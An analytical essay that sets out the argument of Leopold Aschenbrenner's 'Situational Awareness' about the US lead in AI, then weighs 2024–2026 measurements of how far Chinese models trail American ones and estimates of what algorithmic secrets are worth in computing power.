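# The AI Lead in Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness": Growth, Security and the Claim That the Free World Must Prevail

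## What the essays argue about the AI lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a series of essays about how AI will develop by the end of the 2020s and what the United States should do about it. He published it in June 2024, two months after he lost his job at OpenAI. He predicts that AI will soon be able to do the work of the people who build it, that progress will then speed up sharply, and that whichever country is ahead at that point will gain a military advantage no rival can match. He concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China, and that they will fail unless their AI companies get better at keeping secrets.

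### The author

Aschenbrenner comes from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian in 2021. He worked for a while at the FTX Future Fund, part of the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*. Before he turned to AI, he researched the kind of economic growth model that he later applied to AI progress. At OpenAI he joined the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly disclosing internal information. He disputes the circumstances, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*.

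Aschenbrenner says he wrote the essays because perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, could see what was coming, and he wanted to tell everyone else what they saw. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. He has argued against pausing AI development, calls himself an optimist about the technical problem of controlling AI, and worries more about destructive wars and new weapons of mass destruction than about machines with the wrong goals.

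Later in 2024, with no professional investing experience, he started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. The fund bought shares in chipmakers, cloud providers and power companies, and took a private stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Straits Times reported that it gained 270 percent after fees in the first five months of 2026. AI shares then fell. At the end of July the fund's lenders wanted their money back, and Aschenbrenner sold most of its listed shares at a discount to Citadel, a larger hedge fund. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’*, which draws on the New York Times, reports that the fund fell from about $30 billion to about $8 billion within the month, but other reports put it at around $20 billion before the crisis.

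Aschenbrenner was back in the market within days. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 6 that he had made a $400 million bet. In July he had told investors that the firm no longer borrowed from banks to enlarge its positions. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that by November he was talking to brokers and investors about borrowing again and about raising new money in 2027, but had settled neither. The fund then held more than $10 billion, including a stake in Anthropic estimated at $5 billion. Aschenbrenner therefore now has a large financial interest in one American lab and in the construction boom he forecast. His July losses came from falling share prices and borrowed money, and they don't test whether a lead in AI would decide a war.

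### The units he counts in

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a cluster of specialized chips runs for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Running the trained model, called inference, takes little computation per answer, but there are a great many answers, and Aschenbrenner expects the chips that run models to far outnumber the chips that train them. Someone who steals the weights avoids the whole cost of training and needs only the chips to run the copy.

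Aschenbrenner converts tokens into human labor by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Any block of chips that produces 6,000 tokens an hour then counts as one human-equivalent researcher.

Progress he counts in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold gain is two OOMs and a threefold gain is roughly half of one. OOMs are base-10 logarithms, and the convenience of logarithms is that gains which multiply each other simply add up. Aschenbrenner uses this to combine hardware and ideas in a single quantity, effective compute, which is the physical computation that goes into training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

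log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(physical compute) + log₁₀(algorithmic gain)

A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation adds one order of magnitude (OOM), the same gain a lab would get from ten times as many chips.

Aschenbrenner estimates that physical compute and algorithms each add about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, which together increase effective compute tenfold every year. The figure for physical compute comes from estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute. The figure for algorithms comes from studies of how fast the computation needed to reach a fixed score fell, first in image recognition and then in language modeling, and he warns that the language figure has wider error bars. He counts 4.5 to 6 OOMs from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, and compares the jump to that from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expects 3 to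 6 more in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5. The trend alone would give 4, but his best guess allows for a training cluster a thousand times the size of GPT-4's, which he thought plausible by the end of 2027.

Aschenbrenner coined the word "unhobbling" for gains that do not fit on this scale. A practical limit may prevent a model from using abilities it already has, and removing that limit can change what the model is good for without making it larger. For instance, models effectively had to answer math problems immediately until developers prompted them to work step by step. He estimates that this change was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on math and reasoning tasks. Other examples are training on human ratings, access to tools such as a web browser, and longer memory for the documents at hand. He expects further unhobbling to turn the chatbot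 into something like a remote employee who can work independently for weeks and deliver a finished project.

Aschenbrenner uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He calls its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible." Superintelligence is the next stage, in which AI is far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

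### Two meanings of "ahead"

Aschenbrenner usually states the American lead as a time lag, the number of months or years a follower takes to match the leader's current capability. His military argument, however, depends on the capability gap, which is how much better the leader's systems are on a given day. That gap can grow enormously while the time lag stays the same.

If a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly twelve months later, and the leader gains one OOM a year, the follower is one OOM behind and the leader has ten times the effective compute. If the leader then speeds up to five OOMs a year and keeps that pace for a full year, the follower is still twelve months behind, but the gap is five OOMs, a factor of 100,000. In general, the gap equals the leader's gain over the most recent period of the same length as the lag. At a steady pace, this is the lag multiplied by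 the leader's speed.

Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that even a two-year lead would mean a huge difference in capabilities once progress has accelerated.

### The premises

Aschenbrenner's argument can be set out as eight premises and a conclusion, where each step builds on those before it, though he does not number them himself. In the labels below, an estimate is a claim about a quantity that someone could in principle measure now. A forecast is a claim about events that had not happened when he wrote, and a value judgment is a claim about which outcome is better.

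1. The United States leads in AI (an estimate, with a forecast attached). In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail," Aschenbrenner rates the best Chinese models of mid-2024 as comparable at most to those of the second tier of American labs. He expects the leading labs to pull years ahead if they can keep what they know to themselves.

2. The leading labs' algorithmic secrets will be worth a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger (an estimate projected a few years forward). The reasoning, in "Lock Down the Labs," is that gains of half an OOM a year, plus unhobbling, add up to several OOMs before AGI arrives, and that the top labs have stopped publishing them. He adds a second consideration. Developers are running out of internet text to train on, and he thinks that a lab without the new methods for getting past this "data wall" would be stuck however many chips it bought.

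3. Automated AI research will produce five or more OOMs of algorithmic progress in about a year (a forecast). Once AI can do an AI researcher's job, a lab could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers. "From AGI to Superintelligence" asks of them only a tenfold acceleration of the existing trend, and so a decade of progress in a year. Aschenbrenner names the shortage of computing power for experiments as the most important obstacle and judges that it would slow the process without preventing it. In his more gradual version, research runs 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027 and reaches the tenfold speed in 2028 or 2029.

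4. China can compete, by building more than the United States and by taking the algorithms (a forecast). He thinks that China can make good enough chips and add electricity much faster. As for the algorithms, he believes that an insider could convey the essential recipe in a one-hour call. Worse still would be the theft of the weights of an automated researcher, because China could then start its own intelligence explosion from the same point, even if it had been far behind the day before.

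5. Superintelligence decides wars (a forecast). With billions of automated scientists at work on weapons, a country could pass through decades of military development in a few years. His comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a large Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. He holds that the advantage would extend even to disarming a nuclear power.

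6. A lead of one to three years is enough for this, and perhaps mere months (a forecast). The shorter figure is conditional. Aschenbrenner offers it for the case of a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months could separate systems at roughly human level from systems well above it.

7. A healthy lead also buys safety (a forecast about how governments and labs behave under pressure). A leader with two years in hand could stop for six months in the middle of the explosion to make sure that its systems were under control. With two months in hand, he thinks, it would race on regardless. He considers an arms-control treaty unlikely to hold while the race is close, and expects China to accept terms only after it sees that it has lost.

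8. Democracies should be the ones to hold the lead (a value judgment, supported by a forecast). The forecast is that a dictator with superintelligence could remove every internal threat to his rule, since robotic soldiers and police do not mutiny, and could make that rule permanent. The judgment is that this would be a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner does not claim to know the right values. He says that he favors democracy because of that ignorance, since it leaves room to experiment and to correct mistakes.

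He therefore concludes that American labs must protect their secrets and weights from foreign intelligence services, and that the clusters must be in the United States or closely allied democracies. A foreign autocrat can seize a data center in his country, and anyone with physical access to the machines can more easily steal what is on them. He also says the government will end up running the whole effort, though he presents this more as a prediction than a recommendation.

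The argument depends most on premise 3. Aschenbrenner grants that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere. He thinks superintelligence is different because of the pace of invention that follows, and premises 5 and 6 both rely on premise 3 for that pace. Premise 4 makes the argument urgent, because a lead that China could neither outbuild nor steal would not need guarding. Premises 6 and 7 rely on the same limited time, since a lab that stops for six months to check its systems reaches superintelligence six months later.

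Aschenbrenner is more cautious about some of this than his tone suggests. He writes that the error bars on AGI by 2027 are large and that progress could stall at the data wall. He allows that the Chinese government might be incompetent, overregulate its own AI industry, or use superintelligence responsibly, but argues that the United States should not count on any of these. He was definite about the labs, writing in June 2024 that without much better security they would leak the key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

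## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

Aschenbrenner's first premise was that the best Chinese models of mid-2024 were at most level with those of America's second-tier labs. The usual way to check or update that judgment is to estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Published estimates for 2026 range from two to nine months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the lag is measured.

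### Counting months on a capability index

No single test works for both the models of 2023 and those of 2026, because the old tests have become too easy and the new ones are too hard for the old models. Epoch AI therefore combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two.

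Epoch AI measures the lag for each day by finding the best Chinese model available and looking back to the last day when the best American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal. Between 2023 and December 2025, the lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. When this series ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 from April of that year, so the lag was about eight months.

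For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which has an index score of 151.60, on April 20, 2026. GPT-5 scored 150.00 when it came out on August 7, 2025, and no American model beat it by more than a fraction of a point until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45, on November 18. November 17, 2025 was therefore the last day when no American model scored higher than Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 came out 154 days later, a lag of five months.

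The same scores give other answers if the question changes slightly. Someone who asks which American model Kimi K2.6 resembles, and when that model came out, will pick GPT-5 and get a little over eight months. Someone who prefers to start from the difference in points can use the speed of the frontier, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. The best American model on sale that day was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.73, so the difference was 6.13 points:

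lag ≈ 12 months × 6.13 / 14 ≈ 5.3 months

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35, and the last method now gives a lag of 6.6 months. The lag counted by dates had grown by only three days.

All these figures also depend on estimated scores. The confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28, a range that includes GPT-5.4 Pro's score.

A lag measured by dates also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. If no stronger Chinese model had appeared by July 20, April's five-month lag would have grown to eight months. The lag measured on the day of a Chinese release is therefore near its lowest point, and Epoch's averages over many days are higher for the same two countries.

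### Open-weight models are not the same group as Chinese models

Epoch AI's more recent figure compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. From January to late May 2026, Epoch found the best open models four months behind the best closed ones on average. Because the earlier seven-month figure compares different groups, the two figures don't show that China nearly halved the American lead.

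That conclusion would be wrong, mainly because Epoch changed the rule for a tie. The 2026 analysis randomly resamples its test results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples, so a model that loses in 94 of 100 still counts as level. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Epoch's earlier study of open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months, so by Epoch's own comparison open models fell slightly further behind.

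Open models and Chinese models overlap heavily, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But OpenAI and Google have also released open models, and Alibaba keeps Qwen3-Max closed. When the best open model is American, as Llama 2 was when Meta released it in July 2023, the open lag understates China's lag. In the first five months of 2026 the top open models in Epoch's data were Chinese, so the open lag is a fair estimate of the Chinese lag for that period, provided both use the same rule for ties.

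### Gaps in percent

The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of AI statistics, bases its main comparison on user ratings. People put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and a formula much like the one for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. In the 2026 edition, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported under a headline about near parity.

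A percentage gap between chess-style ratings means very little, because only the difference in points matters. If the leader's rating is around 1,500, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and the formula predicts that voters will prefer the leader's answer 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. Voters also tend to ask questions that both models can answer and whose answers they can judge themselves, so although these ratings are a good guide to what ordinary users notice, they are a poor guide to whether a model could do AI research.

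Percentages from tests with right answers are easier to interpret, but they depend on which test is used. On October 5, 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3 percent behind the best American one, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3 percent gap is on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

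A slightly later Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, took its scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into its own index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28 percent lower. Part of the gap came from tests that Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models do worse.

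Journalists used both "record low" and "falling behind" as headlines for these two comparisons in the same autumn. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* notes that evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year while people kept describing China as catching up. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score was rising on the same test.

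### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026. The measured gap with American models depended heavily on who picked the tests. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) used its own set of tests and found the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

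CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the published scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

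The individual results are more informative than the total. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics competitions, so close to the maximum that these tests no longer distinguish the leading models. On a public set of programming problems it scored 74 percent, against 81 for GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on tests whose contents the developers had not seen. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a largely private test of abstract reasoning, they scored 46 and 79 percent.

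This is what one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known tests, but the private tests may also happen to measure skills in which American models are stronger. CAISI is also an agency of one of the two competing governments, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a standard science test, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. Epoch also reports evidence that open models generally do worse on private tests than closed ones. The eight-month estimate therefore deserves more trust than the two-month one.

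CAISI next evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had claimed that its model ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek's model and well below the 60 percent that CAISI had measured for the older Opus 4.6.

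### Cybersecurity tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured something narrower: how well these models can break into computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

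AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and CAISI got the same result on its own cyber tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new, so its lag on this test was longer than AISI's headline range. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of them, and a model may stall because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking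 skill. But an automated researcher would also have to sustain long tasks, so these results are more relevant to Aschenbrenner's argument.

AISI warns against applying its cyber figures to other abilities and declined to project them forward. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. The lag of four to seven months is how long open models took to match the models that came before those jumps. If the lag held, a Chinese open model would match the April models between August and November 2026.

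Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, still trailed the best American models in the two institutes' joint test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a set of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the strongest American models used an average of 20 to gain full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months. By contrast, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself chose, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

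### What a lag in months leaves out

All these measurements use models that outsiders can test, and labs hold some systems back. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, according to the dates in Epoch's data, but released it on April 16, 2025. Counting from the announcement instead of the release therefore adds about four months to any lag measured against o3. Epoch's data also include a mathematics system that Google DeepMind had not released and that has no index score. Chinese labs may hold models back as well, but Epoch expects that, on balance, its figures understate the gap between open and closed models, though nobody outside the labs can measure by how much.

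Imitation distorts the figures in the other direction. A lab can raise its model's scores by training it on a better model's answers, a practice known as distillation, without working out how to produce such answers itself. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that distillation explains much of the Chinese labs' progress, though several of the labs deny it. To the extent that the belief is true, the lag measures how quickly a follower can copy what the leader sells to the public. It would then be a poor guide to the period Aschenbrenner's argument depends on, when the leader keeps its best system inside the company to do research.

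A lag also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. If two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times the chips would have ten times the automated researchers. The country with fewer chips can narrow that difference if its model is cheaper to run. At list prices, one attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But companies can sell below cost, and DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack.

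### The series, and the range it supports

The table lists the lags in date order. For rows where a Chinese model had still not surpassed an older American one, the lag is the time since the American model came out.

| Date | Models compared | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Yi-34B, still below GPT-4 (March 2023) | Epoch AI index | more than 7 months |
| May 2024 | First Chinese model to pass GPT-4 (March 2023) | Epoch AI index | 14 months |
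| January–September 2025 | Open models and the closed frontier | AISI cyber tests | 6–10 months |
| December 2025 | Best Chinese models, still below o3 (April 2025) | Epoch AI index | about 8 months |
| January–May 2026 | Best open and best closed models | Epoch AI index | 4 months; 6 under the stricter rule |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 and the American frontier of November 2025 | Epoch AI index, worked above | 5 months |
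| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 (August 2025) | CAISI, five fields | 8 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | CAISI, overall | 6 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI, network attack | just under 7 months |
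| September 2026 | Open models and the frontier | Mozilla's estimate, in Tom's Hardware | 3–6 months |
| Autumn 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch's estimate, in Tom's Hardware | 6–7 months |

The table omits the nine-month figure from the Tom's Hardware article because that figure is a forecast of what tighter American controls on chips and distillation might do.

The evidence from 2026 supports a lag of six to eight months for released models across a broad range of skills, falling to about five months on the day of a strong Chinese release. The estimate drops to four months only if one counts statistical ties as equality or looks only at short cyber tasks. The gap between the labs' best internal systems could be several months longer, and none of these methods would detect it.

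Aschenbrenner's judgment was fair when he made it, because in the spring of 2024 Chinese labs had only just matched a 14-month-old American model. But his judgment did not hold throughout the next two years. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of every model from Google, Meta and xAI. By late autumn Google and Meta were ahead of the Chinese labs again.

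The measured lag has been under a year since 2025 and shows no sign of growing into the several-year lead that Aschenbrenner forecast for labs that guarded their secrets. This counts against his forecast only if the labs did guard them. Whether doing so would have produced such a long lead depends on how valuable the secrets are.

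## Pricing algorithmic secrets in computing power

In "Lock Down the Labs," Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic secrets are worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He estimates that American export controls, which keep the best AI chips out of China, are worth perhaps 3x. If both figures are right, the secrets are worth more than the advantage the United States protects with its export controls.

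Aschenbrenner's estimate that algorithmic secrets are worth 10x to 100x more computing power comes from extending the trend in algorithmic efficiency, 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, over a lead of several years. He gives no such estimate for a method of getting past the data wall.

### From years to multipliers and back

If algorithms improve at a steady rate, a lead in methods converts into computing power like this, with the rate in OOMs a year and the lag in years:

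value of the secrets = 10^(rate × lag)

At 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, 10x is two years of algorithmic progress and 100x is four. Aschenbrenner's estimate that the secrets are worth 10x to 100x in computing power therefore assumes that China falls two to four years behind. Epoch's average lag for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025 was seven months, which at the same rate is worth 10^(0.5 × 7/12), or about 2x.

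The lag includes only the advances that the follower has not made itself. If Chinese labs made half of the leader's yearly gain through their own research, the gap would grow by 0.25 OOMs a year and take four years to reach 10x. By June 2026, two years after the essays came out, the leader would have had a 10x advantage if Chinese labs had learned nothing in the meantime, and Chinese models were six to eight months behind.

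The 2x figure also assumes that the follower trails by seven months in computing power as well as in methods. On Aschenbrenner's count, effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a seven-month lag is a gap of 3.8x in all. Better methods account for the full 3.8x if both sides trained with the same amount of computation, but for only 1.3x if the leader used three times as much. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of each side's training compute as well as the lag in months.

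### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from how much less computation newer models need to reach the same score. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why such estimates depend on the score chosen. If the target is easy, better algorithms look unimportant because old methods can reach it with a little more computation. Old methods might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms.

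For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error L from its size N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" assumes that each unit of model size and data counts for more every year, and fits the rate of improvement to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. It finds that the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7x a year, or 0.43 OOMs, a little below Aschenbrenner's round figure of 0.5. The estimate covers only the main training run and leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and better prompting, which Aschenbrenner would mostly call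 unhobbling.

Critics have found a serious problem with the method, which treats all labs as having equally good algorithms on any given date. The labs that spent most on computation may also have had the best algorithms, and the formula cannot easily separate the two effects. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill, an economist who checked the work, argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

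Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different approach. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability a lab gains from more computation with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one lab trained with the same recipe. The estimate uses only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

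These estimates are very uncertain. Two of the Llama families give 5x and 4x. The third gives 20x because extra computation helped those models less, which leaves more of the overall progress attributed to algorithms. Across all three, the range is 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x. Tracking the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models gives 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

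Epoch's review puts the current rate at about 10x a year once later training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The same author also worked on the 2024 estimate, so the review is not independent confirmation.

The lowest recent estimate, 2.1x a year, comes from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods and projected the differences to larger ones. They could account for a gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023. The older trend implies about 22,000x over the same period, but Ho and Besiroglu's team had treated that figure with caution because no pair of models in its data showed a gain of even 10,000x.

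The table applies the formula to each central rate. Its last column gives the lag at which the value of secrets would equal Aschenbrenner's 3x figure for export controls.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Lag worth 10x | Lag worth 100x | Value of a 7-month lag | Lag worth 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 37 months | 74 months | 1.5x | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7x | 28 months | 56 months | 1.8x | 13 months |
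| Aschenbrenner | 3.2x | 24 months | 48 months | 2.0x | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 15 months | 31 months | 2.8x | 7 months |
| Epoch AI's review | 10x | 12 months | 24 months | 3.8x | 6 months |

At any of these rates, a seven-month lead in methods is worth between 1.5x and 4x as much computing power. The multiple reaches 10x only at a rate of 50x a year, the top of the 2025 range. Aschenbrenner's lower figure becomes plausible if the fast estimates are right and the lead grows to a year or more.

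### Gains that depend on the size of the cluster

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from the most important methods depends on the scale at which they are used, whereas the formula gives a better method the same multiplier for everyone. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. At the smallest scale they report, all the newer methods they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9x. At the much larger scale of 2023 models, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers alone gave a gain of 352x.

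Another 3.7x came from the "Chinchilla" rule of increasing model size and training data in equal proportion as computation grows. Measured in OOMs, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the team could explain. Most of the other improvements they tested gave less than 2x each and hardly changed with scale.

A secret of this kind is less useful to a country with fewer chips. By the team's figures, the gain from the newer designs nearly doubled with each tenfold increase in computation, so a rival that stole such a method and ran it on a cluster a tenth the size would get a little over half the gain. If the method gave the leader a 100x gain, the rival would still get more than 50x.

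Many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and is quoted in Epoch's review. A spy who copied a list of promising small experiments would not know which ones work at large scale. That knowledge may be the most valuable secret, and a lab with little computing power cannot easily find it out for itself.

The experiments are small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Because the team projected the results across roughly five OOMs of computation, a modest error in the measured slope would greatly change the 352x figure. The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on training data.

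Data may be the larger omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of switching the model design from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2 and switching the training text from a 2019 collection of web pages linked on Reddit to a carefully filtered 2025 collection. Switching the text made more difference, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models hardly mattered. If they are right, part of what Aschenbrenner calls an algorithmic secret is a large body of selected text and the machinery for producing it. An engineer could explain how to build these, but could not hand them over in a one-hour call.

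### Separate tricks add up to less than their product

Adding gains in OOMs is valid only if the gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by measuring a set of improvements one at a time and then together. Multiplying the individual gains predicts 21.7x, but the actual combined gain was 7.9x. One possible reason is that two improvements partly fix the same problem, so the second adds less.

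Measured in OOMs, the combination kept about two-thirds of the expected gain. If stolen secrets overlapped to the same degree, a collection expected to give 100x would give about 22x. The same caution applies when Aschenbrenner adds unhobbling to algorithmic efficiency, since better training may already provide some of what a later fix would have added.

A secret's value also depends on what the lab that obtains it already knows. A mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token, needs about half as much computation as an ordinary Transformer. If a lab trains such models on ever-larger clusters, its measured algorithmic advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x. Chinese labs already use Transformers, so an American secret is worth only what it adds to the Transformer. The historical rates include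 gains from the Transformer and Chinchilla, both of which their inventors published, so they overstate how quickly secrets would accumulate if the next few years bring only small refinements.

### The cost of catching up

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. Like the other fastest published rates, its estimate doesn't measure the leader's progress. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a dozen levels on the Artificial Analysis index, its researcher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less computation than any before them.

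The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year. Weighting the levels by how reliable the researcher judged them to be gives an average of about 60x. The individual results run from 2x to almost 30,000x a year, so MIRI offers 20x as an overall guess, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

One commenter objected that the high figures came from Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which were easy to beat because they had used a lot of computation to make up for weak methods. Without those two models, the weighted average fell to 44x, but the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew the objection but still considered the method unreliable, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests.

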